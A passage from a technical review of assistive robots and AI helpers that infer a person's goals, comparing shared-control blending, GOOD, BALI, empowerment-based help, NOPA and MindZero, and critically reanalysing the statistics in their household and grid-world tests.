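motion = α · robot's motion + (1 − α) · person's motion

The person has full control until one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, when the robot's share of control, α, rises from zero to 0.1. If the person then steers left at 10 centimetres per second and the robot wrongly pulls right at the same speed, the arm still moves left at 8 centimetres per second. Only the person can open or close the gripper. This robot commits to its most likely goal, but its small share of control limits the harm from a wrong guess.

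Twelve people compared the particle filter with an unassisted joystick and two other assistants, SAPS and CASPER. Users told SAPS the goal aloud, while CASPER inferred a goal and then took over the task. When the robot already had suitable skills for a task, the particle filter succeeded more often and finished sooner than either of the others. It was about as fast and successful as the unassisted joystick, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred it, and users complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

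In another scene, the robot started without any skills. People steered it through the whole task the first time, and a language model used the recordings to write code for the next attempt. By the third attempt, every trial succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. However, people repeated this scene only with the new method, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A helper in an apartment can't easily copy the blending, because it moves plates with its own hands. It can't move a plate slightly toward the wrong table and rely on the person to steer it to the right one.

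### Goals stated in ordinary language

People can also say what they want, and may change or refine it as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an Open-Universe Assistance Game, which replaces the single fixed goal of earlier assistance games with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies.

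In one example, a person asks for cake ingredients, later specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and then adds that it must contain no dairy. The helper doesn't need to have listed "vanilla, for 12, no dairy" as a possible goal beforehand. But scoring by the number of satisfied goals treats them all as equally important, so a cart that breaks the dairy rule loses one point, the same as a cart with the wrong brand of flour.

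Finding the best strategy for such a game is intractable, so Ma and colleagues offer a practical method called GOOD. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) presented an earlier form of it. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new lists of goals, which may include things the person hasn't mentioned, and removes lists that no longer make sense. One version of GOOD then asks a language model for the most likely list. The other has it compare lists in pairs, using 30% of the possible pairs.

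A list that wins a comparison gains two win points, and the loser gains two loss points. If the model judges both equally likely, each gains one win point. If it judges both equally unlikely, each gains one loss point. With *W* win points and *L* loss points, the list's score is

score = (*W* + 1) ÷ (*W* + *L* + 2)

The helper acts on a list if this score is at least 0.85 and its variance is no more than 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give a score of 0.875 (7/8). A list with one loss needs eight wins.

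Unlike the probabilities in the picnic example, these scores don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low if every list is poor. GOOD always keeps a placeholder goal for "other", which the model can choose when nothing else fits. The drawback is that two rival lists can both pass. If the model judges them equally likely five times, each scores 0.857, and the helper may act on both.

#### Good at ranking, weaker at proposing

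Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Pairwise comparison found the correct answer every time when the candidates were guaranteed to include it in several wordings. When a language model had to generate ten candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The questions weren't about people's goals, but the results suggest that even an excellent method of ranking goals depends on the true goal being among the candidates.

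Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD as a household robot in AI2-THOR, with a language model playing the person. Human raters gave its actions 63.5% with pairwise comparison and 61.9% with simple prompting, compared with 43.8% for a helper that used the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. A language model acting as judge gave 75.9%, 48.1% and 29.1%, respectively. Ma and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.85 between the human and model ratings to support using the judge in their main experiments. But that figure can be reproduced from just these three pairs of averages, and the judge's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 27.8 points, while the human scores differed by only 1.6.

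An outside test in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable. It used 967 simulated cooking sessions in which a person and a robot took turns. The person stated preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and then made one of 30 recipes. The table shows what happened when the robot didn't have the list of recipes, and how many mistakes it made when it did. A mistake is an unnecessary step, and the average recipe took about 23 steps.

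| Helper | True goal ranked first | True goal in top three | Mistakes without the list | Mistakes with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.44 | 4.98 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.90 | 1.92 |

BALI, the method Ghose and colleagues propose, uses the person's words and actions, while GOOD uses only the words. Without the list, the two ranked the true recipe first about equally often, yet GOOD made almost three times as many mistakes. GOOD chose actions for the top goal alone, while BALI added up each action's relevance to all the plausible goals and looked a few steps ahead. The test doesn't separate the effects of these differences, but the result fits the case for hedging, provided the true goal is somewhere on the list.

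BALI could also ask questions, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asked roughly two questions per session, which cut its mistakes to between 3.12 and 4.10, depending on the language model.

### Helping without a goal

A helper can avoid the list altogether by making it easier for the person to do whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measure this with empowerment, the person's ability to bring about many different future states. Formally, the empowerment of a state *s* is

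E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*ₜ | *s*)

Here *A* is a sequence of *t* actions by the person, and *S*ₜ is the state it leads to. I is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of actions determines the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among action sequences. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach in *t* steps. Someone blocked in by boxes who can reach only one state has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Clearing a path so that they can reach eight states raises it to 3 bits.

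Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. Opening every door therefore gives the person no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones.

#### Moving blocks out of the way

In the paper's main comparison, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre of a grid. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

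| Robot | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

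Goal inference worked best when the list of guesses was short and included the true goal. Listing every square ensured that the true goal was included, but worked no better than a short list that omitted the goal, because it left the robot too uncertain.

In each failure, the robot put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then stood next to it and waited. The robot got no new evidence while the person stood still, so neither of them moved again. Du and colleagues note that if the robot had switched to empowerment at that point, it would have moved the block away, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

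With the person in the centre, empowerment took 2.23 more steps than inference from a correct short list. Suppose a goal missing from the list would add 20 steps instead of trapping the person for good. Empowerment would then be better on average if the chance of the goal being missing were above 2.23/20, or about 11%.

#### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program that could not see the flags adjusted the player's controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program simulated random moves and measured how widely the final positions varied.

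Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the program received a bonus for this variety, and 17% when it didn't. The bonus led the program to slow and steady the craft, which helps with any landing site. The comparison program had to rely on the player's recent inputs for clues about the site, so the experiment didn't compare the bonus with explicit goal inference. When the bonus was too large, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

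#### Opening every door and finishing nothing

The main objection to empowerment, as the hovering craft shows, is that keeping every option open may advance none of them. A set table gives the person no more options than a bare one, so empowerment offers no reason to set it. The measure also counts a plate on the floor and a plate on the table as equally valuable outcomes. Puig and colleagues argue that helping in a real home without knowing the goal would often be counterproductive, and their household tests include a helper of this kind.

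The argument for empowerment is that it is safer when the helper can't trust any list of goals. On the grid, it took a few extra steps but never left the person stuck, whereas goal inference with a wrong list failed in up to 45% of trials. The faster approximation failed once in 100 trials from the corner, because an inaccurate estimate can still lead the robot to block the goal.

This safety covers only the person whose options the helper counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes grid worlds in which both goal inference and empowerment could leave a bystander with less control than if the robot had acted at random. In one setup, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the robot learned to leave the box in place because moving it never helped the user. A household robot might similarly clear a hallway for one resident by piling the boxes outside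 another's bedroom.

### Which homes suit which remedy

Proposing new goals works best where people talk about what they are doing and mostly do things that are common in a language model's training data, such as cooking. Mistakes must also do little harm, since the right goal may appear only after a few wrong ones, and there must be enough time to compute. BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step on a real robot, which is acceptable while a stew simmers but too slow for helping someone set a table. A fixed list of goals is still better in a household that repeats the same few chores. GOOD and BALI both made less than half as many mistakes when they were given the 30 recipes.

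Empowerment suits homes where the person has trouble moving around or reaching things. Someone who uses a walking frame benefits from a clear hallway wherever they are going, and someone with weak hands benefits from an open cabinet whatever they want from it. Empowerment is also the better choice when the person's goals are too unusual to predict or when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. It does little for an able person in a tidy kitchen, who can already reach everything. The helper can save that person time only by moving the right objects to the right place, which requires guessing their goal.

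## What tests in simulated homes found

A helper for an able person has to guess that person's goal, and the Online Watch-And-Help challenge measures how much time that guessing saves. Two studies have used it to compare complete helpers. Puig and colleagues tested NOPA against simpler designs, and Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero against much larger language models. In both, helpers that tracked several possible goals saved more time than helpers that acted on one, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from hedging.

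### NOPA and the simpler helpers

Puig and colleagues ran every helper on the same 100 test episodes in unfamiliar apartments. The helpers differed in where their possible goals came from and how they used those goals to choose an action.

| Helper | Possible goals | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| NOPA | Up to 20 from the network, checked by inverse planning | Best subtask score |
| Top guess | The network's most likely goal, picked again at every step | Plan for that goal |
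| Most common first action | The same as NOPA | One plan per goal, then the first action that most plans share |
| Empowerment-style | 20 random goals, drawn again at every step | The subtask that appears most often in the predicted plans |
| Random goal | One random goal for the whole episode | Plan for that goal |
| Oracle | The true goal | Plan for that goal |

NOPA gave the largest speedup of the helpers that didn't know the goal. Puig and colleagues give a number for the speedup from the oracle, which did know the goal (1.29), but show the others only as bars in a chart, so readers can rank the helpers but can't tell exactly how far apart they were.

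NOPA did better than the top-guess helper, and its lead grew when the network had less training data. The lead may not come only from hedging between goals instead of committing to one. NOPA also considers more goals, checks them against the person's actions and uses a different planner, and any of these differences could account for part of the lead.

The helper that takes the most common first action is a better test of the planner, because it has the same possible goals as NOPA. It can choose badly when plans need the same objects but start with different ones. Suppose 12 of 20 particles involve setting a table and the other eight involve stocking the fridge. Four of the table plans start with a plate, four with a fork and four with a glass, while all eight fridge plans start with an apple. The helper goes for the apple because it is the most common first step, although all 12 table plans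 need a plate. NOPA's subtask score counts all 12 of those plans toward getting the plate.

The empowerment-style helper's speedup was low, which Puig and colleagues take as evidence that effective help requires inferring the goal. But this helper has little in common with the empowerment robot that Du and colleagues built, which estimated how many different states the person could reach. Puig and colleagues' helper counted how often a subtask came up in plans for random goals, and ignored what the person was doing. If it drew evenly from all 661 goals, about 19 in 20 of the goals it drew would concern the dishwasher or the fridge, even while the person was setting a table. Its low speedup is therefore better evidence against ignoring the person's actions than against empowerment.

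### Taking NOPA apart

Puig and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of NOPA at a time. Without inverse planning, the helper accepted whatever goals the network proposed, and the speedup fell significantly. They used an F1 score over the goal predicates to measure how well each version inferred the goal. In the one episode they plot in detail, full NOPA reached a fairly high score much earlier than the version without inverse planning. Inferring the goal early is useful because most of the objects still have to be moved.

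Replacing the network's proposals with uniformly random ones made goal inference much worse. Inverse planning can reject bad guesses but can't generate good ones, and random guesses are rarely right when there are so many possible goals. If the helper draws 20 goals evenly from 661, the batch contains the person's exact goal only 3% of the time. It contains a table-setting goal about 31% of the time, so a helper watching somebody set a table would need about three batches on average to find even the right chore.

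The third change stopped the helper from returning objects it no longer needed. This barely affected the speedup but caused 11.2% more needless changes to the apartment. A fork left on the wrong shelf rarely delays the current chore, so putting it back would have seemed almost pointless if the study had reported only speedup.

Inverse planning might contribute less with a person who doesn't run on the same planner that NOPA uses for its predictions.

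### Ten people and NOPA

Puig and colleagues also tested the helpers with ten people who had never used the system, running 40 trials on ten of the test episodes. In each trial, a person worked either alone or with one of three helpers (NOPA, the top-guess helper or the random-goal helper), without knowing which. The helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated person.

NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between human players and the planner (p = 0.40), but this doesn't show that it helped both equally. The results are also consistent with a difference several times larger than the one observed. Across ten pairs of results, the observed difference was 0.87 standard errors (*t* = 0.87), so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 times that difference in the opposite direction to 3.6 times in the same direction.

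The baseline also rests on few trials. If Puig and colleagues divided the forty trials evenly over ten episodes and four conditions, each combination had one trial. The time a task took "alone" would then come from one person's attempt, and if that person was slow with the controls, every helper on that task would seem more helpful than it was.

### Language models in the same challenge

Zhang and colleagues changed only the part of the helper that infers the goal. Every language model they tested passed its guesses to NOPA's helping planner, so differences in their results come mainly from the quality of those guesses. The researchers report speedup as a percentage, averaged over three runs of each of 16 test episodes. The third column converts each average into steps for a chore that takes one person 100 steps alone.

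| Source of the possible goals | Speedup | Steps for a 100-step chore | Computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | 102 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 98 | 656.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 2.3% | 98 | 244.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 98 | 213.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 91 | Not public |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 89 | 1,101.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 85 | Not public |
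| MindZero with Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3% | 96 | 235.1 |
| MindZero with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 85 | 608.4 |
| MindZero with Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 84 | 201.2 |

"Untrained" here means without MindZero's training, which turned two nearly useless models into good helpers. The best result was 19.1%, against 17.7% for the strongest baseline, a gap of about one step in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues describe the best result as significantly higher, but with 16 episodes and no error margins, the two are best read as a tie. The advantage in computation is clearer, at least against Qwen3-235B, which used more than five times as many operations and saved fewer steps.

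Qwen3-235B also supplied the scores used to train MindZero, so the small model became a better helper than the model that scored it. This is probably because scoring a proposed goal is easier than coming up with ten good ones. But in their earlier work on AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. For example, it might confuse two fridge goals that differ by one apple, though that mistake would do little harm.

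Llama-3.2-3B gained only two points from MindZero's training. It couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect it picked up the poor quality of those answers along with the format. Yet the version built on the same base model scored highest of the three MindZero versions, with 77.8% correct, on a separate set of questions about what a person in a home wants and believes. Qwen3-4B, the best helper, scored lowest with 72.7%. Those questions offer two answers to choose from, whereas a helper has to come up with the possible goals itself at every step.

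#### Large models without time to think

Zhang and colleagues had the large models act without extended reasoning because a helper has to act in real time. The effect of extended reasoning on helping is therefore unknown, and its effect on the household questions was mixed. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 65.0% to 73.5%, but Qwen3-235B's accuracy stayed at about 54% while its computation rose 33-fold.

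A helper could reason longer at a few important moments, such as before it picks a table, and act quickly otherwise, but the study did not test this. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash are no longer their makers' newest models, so their results may understate what a large model can do now.

### Why ten guesses can be worse than one

Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the method removed.

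| Version of MindZero | Speedup | Steps for a 100-step chore |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% | 84 |
| No prior | 17.0% | 85 |
| One hypothesis | 10.3% | 91 |
| No entropy term | 5.2% | 95 |

The prior mattered least, perhaps because the hints in the prompt already rule out many implausible goals.

A model that named only its best guess lost almost half of the speedup. This compares hedging with committing more cleanly than the NOPA study does, because the planner and base model stay the same.

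In the last row, the model without the entropy term still listed several goals, yet surprisingly it helped less than the model that listed only one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from the full method to overconfidence. That can explain a fall to about 10%, but not to 5%, because a model that gives all the probability to its best goal should do about as well as one that names only that goal.

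The other nine goals may be the cause. Once they have almost no probability, they barely affect the reward, so training does little to make them sensible. But they can still affect the helper. NOPA's planner uses the shortest time in any particle, so one bad guess that has the person delivering a plate within a few steps could make the helper leave the plate alone. And if the planner weights particles equally, as in NOPA, the nine bad goals would outweigh the good one. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the planner uses the model's probabilities, so this explanation is a conjecture.

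Chance could also explain the order of the last two rows. They differ by about four steps in a hundred over 16 episodes, and a second round of training might reverse them. The gap between the full method and the version without the entropy term is much larger, about 11 steps, and harder to attribute to chance.

### A helper that keeps changing its mind

The large models did worst in the grid world. The person there wants to join two of eight coloured blocks, so there are 28 possible pairs. At every step, the model receives a picture of the grid and outputs two pairs with a probability for each. The helper then chooses an action by its average value over those two pairs.

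In 20 test episodes, each run with three random seeds, MindZero produced speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with its two base models. The speedup was 1.0% with Qwen3-VL-235B and zero with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues found that the guesses of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed constantly, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended.

This is the problem of the helper that walks back and forth with a plate, and averaging did not prevent it. An average over two goals gives the other 26 no weight. If the model outputs a different pair at the next step, the average changes completely. A helper needs both a belief that carries over between steps and a good rule for acting on it.

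Gemini-3-Flash, which didn't help in the grid, did almost as well as MindZero in the household. This may be because the household helper carries its hypotheses forward with a sequential Monte Carlo step, which could smooth out sudden changes. Zhang and colleagues describe this step only for the household. But the household models also read text instead of pictures, and the chores last longer, so the two tests don't isolate the cause.

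MindZero also had some advantages in the grid comparison. Its instructions included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer block first, and it had to name the blocks in that order. The large models' prompts had no such requirement. MindZero had trained on 1,000 episodes with the same kind of person.

Some of the large models may have had trouble reading the pictures, and a model that can't tell which block the person is approaching has no stable evidence from which to infer the person's goal. On two-choice questions about the same grid world, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.2 got 50.7% right and Gemini-3-Flash got 68.0%, compared with 95.0% for the better MindZero model.

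### Twelve people and three helpers

Zhang and colleagues then asked 12 students at Johns Hopkins University to take the simulated person's place in four of the household test tasks. The students worked alone or with a helper that used MindZero, Gemini-3-Flash or untrained Qwen3-4B. The table gives the average number of steps.

| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
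| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

These averages are close to the simulated ones for untrained Qwen3-4B and MindZero, and somewhat higher for Gemini-3-Flash. That is encouraging, because MindZero had learned only from a planner's behaviour. But the students had an easier job than someone in a real kitchen, because their screen listed the visible objects and showed their progress toward the goal and what the helper was doing.

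In the trial with real people, Gemini-3-Flash had a higher average speedup than MindZero, though the paper reports that the difference was not significant (paired t-test, p = 0.24). However, Zhang and colleagues say on their conference slides that MindZero had the best speedup with both simulated and real people.

That test seems to rest on only four pairs of numbers. The published standard errors match the spread across the four task averages, and a paired test on those averages gives a one-sided p of 0.24 and a two-sided p of 0.49. Four tasks are too few to show that the two helpers are equally good. The evidence that MindZero's training helped is stronger. The same two-sided test between MindZero and untrained Qwen3-4B gives p = 0.03, and MindZero needed fewer steps on all four tasks.

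The untrained model sped the students up by 2.6% on average, but on task 5 they needed 11 more steps with it than without it. They needed 14 fewer steps with it on task 3, which offset the slowdown in the average.

### Can the two studies' speedups be compared?

Both studies use the same formula. To measure the person's time alone, Zhang and colleagues include a helper that stands still, while Puig and colleagues include no helper. This should make little difference unless the idle helper blocks a doorway. Written as a decimal, the form Puig and colleagues use, MindZero's 19.1% is 0.191, about 15% of their oracle's 1.29.

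We can't conclude that MindZero captured 15% of the possible help, because Zhang and colleagues did not run an oracle on their own 16 episodes, where the best possible speedup may have been much lower. The partial observability they describe could have reduced it, since an agent that has to search for objects can't help as quickly as one that sees them all. But it is unclear how much their helper could see. The sample prompt lists the contents of the fridge and the cabinets, so the model that infers the goal appears to have more information than someone standing in the kitchen would.

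MindZero also did not run NOPA's own goal inference, so its tests don't show whether a trained language model infers goals better than a small network with inverse planning. Running both on the same episodes, with an oracle for reference, would answer the question. Only the goal inference would need to be replaced, since MindZero already uses NOPA's planner.

### How little a wrong goal costs here

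In the MindZero tests, a helper with a random goal lengthened a 100-step chore by only about two steps. In the grid world, it added no steps on average, although Zhang and colleagues warn of large penalties. Random goals did much more harm in the original Watch-And-Help study, where the helper often undid the person's work.

The household figure could be so small for several reasons. A random goal is sometimes partly right, and the gains from lucky guesses offset some of the losses from the others. If a quarter of the random goals suited the chore and gave a 20% speedup, the rest would have to average −9.6% to produce the overall −2.2%. NOPA's planner also penalizes effort and moving objects, so a helper using it is often idle. And if the random-goal helper drew a new goal at every step, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify, it would rarely finish placing anything.

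Because wrong help adds so few steps, this benchmark favours helpers that act while unsure. Suppose a wrong goal adds 2 steps to a 100-step chore and a right one saves 16, as MindZero did. Horvitz's formula then gives a threshold of 2 ÷ (16 + 2), or about 0.11, so acting can save steps on average even when the goal is probably wrong. Both numbers are rough, since random goals are sometimes right and MindZero's are sometimes wrong. But a helper tuned on this benchmark could learn to act on very weak evidence, which would do more damage in a home where people have to put things back.

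The version of MindZero with one hypothesis needed 91 steps, compared with 84 for the full version, but it still did better than no helper at all. Relying on a single guess mostly deprived the person of help they could have had, rather than creating extra work. In these tests, hedging helped mainly by letting the helper find useful things to do sooner, so the tests are a weaker guide to how well hedging prevents harm.

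Speedup doesn't measure most of that harm, because an episode ends as soon as the required objects are in place. Puig and colleagues counted needless changes for NOPA, which is the only measure of mess in either study. Zhang and colleagues report no such count, so a helper that left three unwanted plates on the coffee table could score as well as one that left none.
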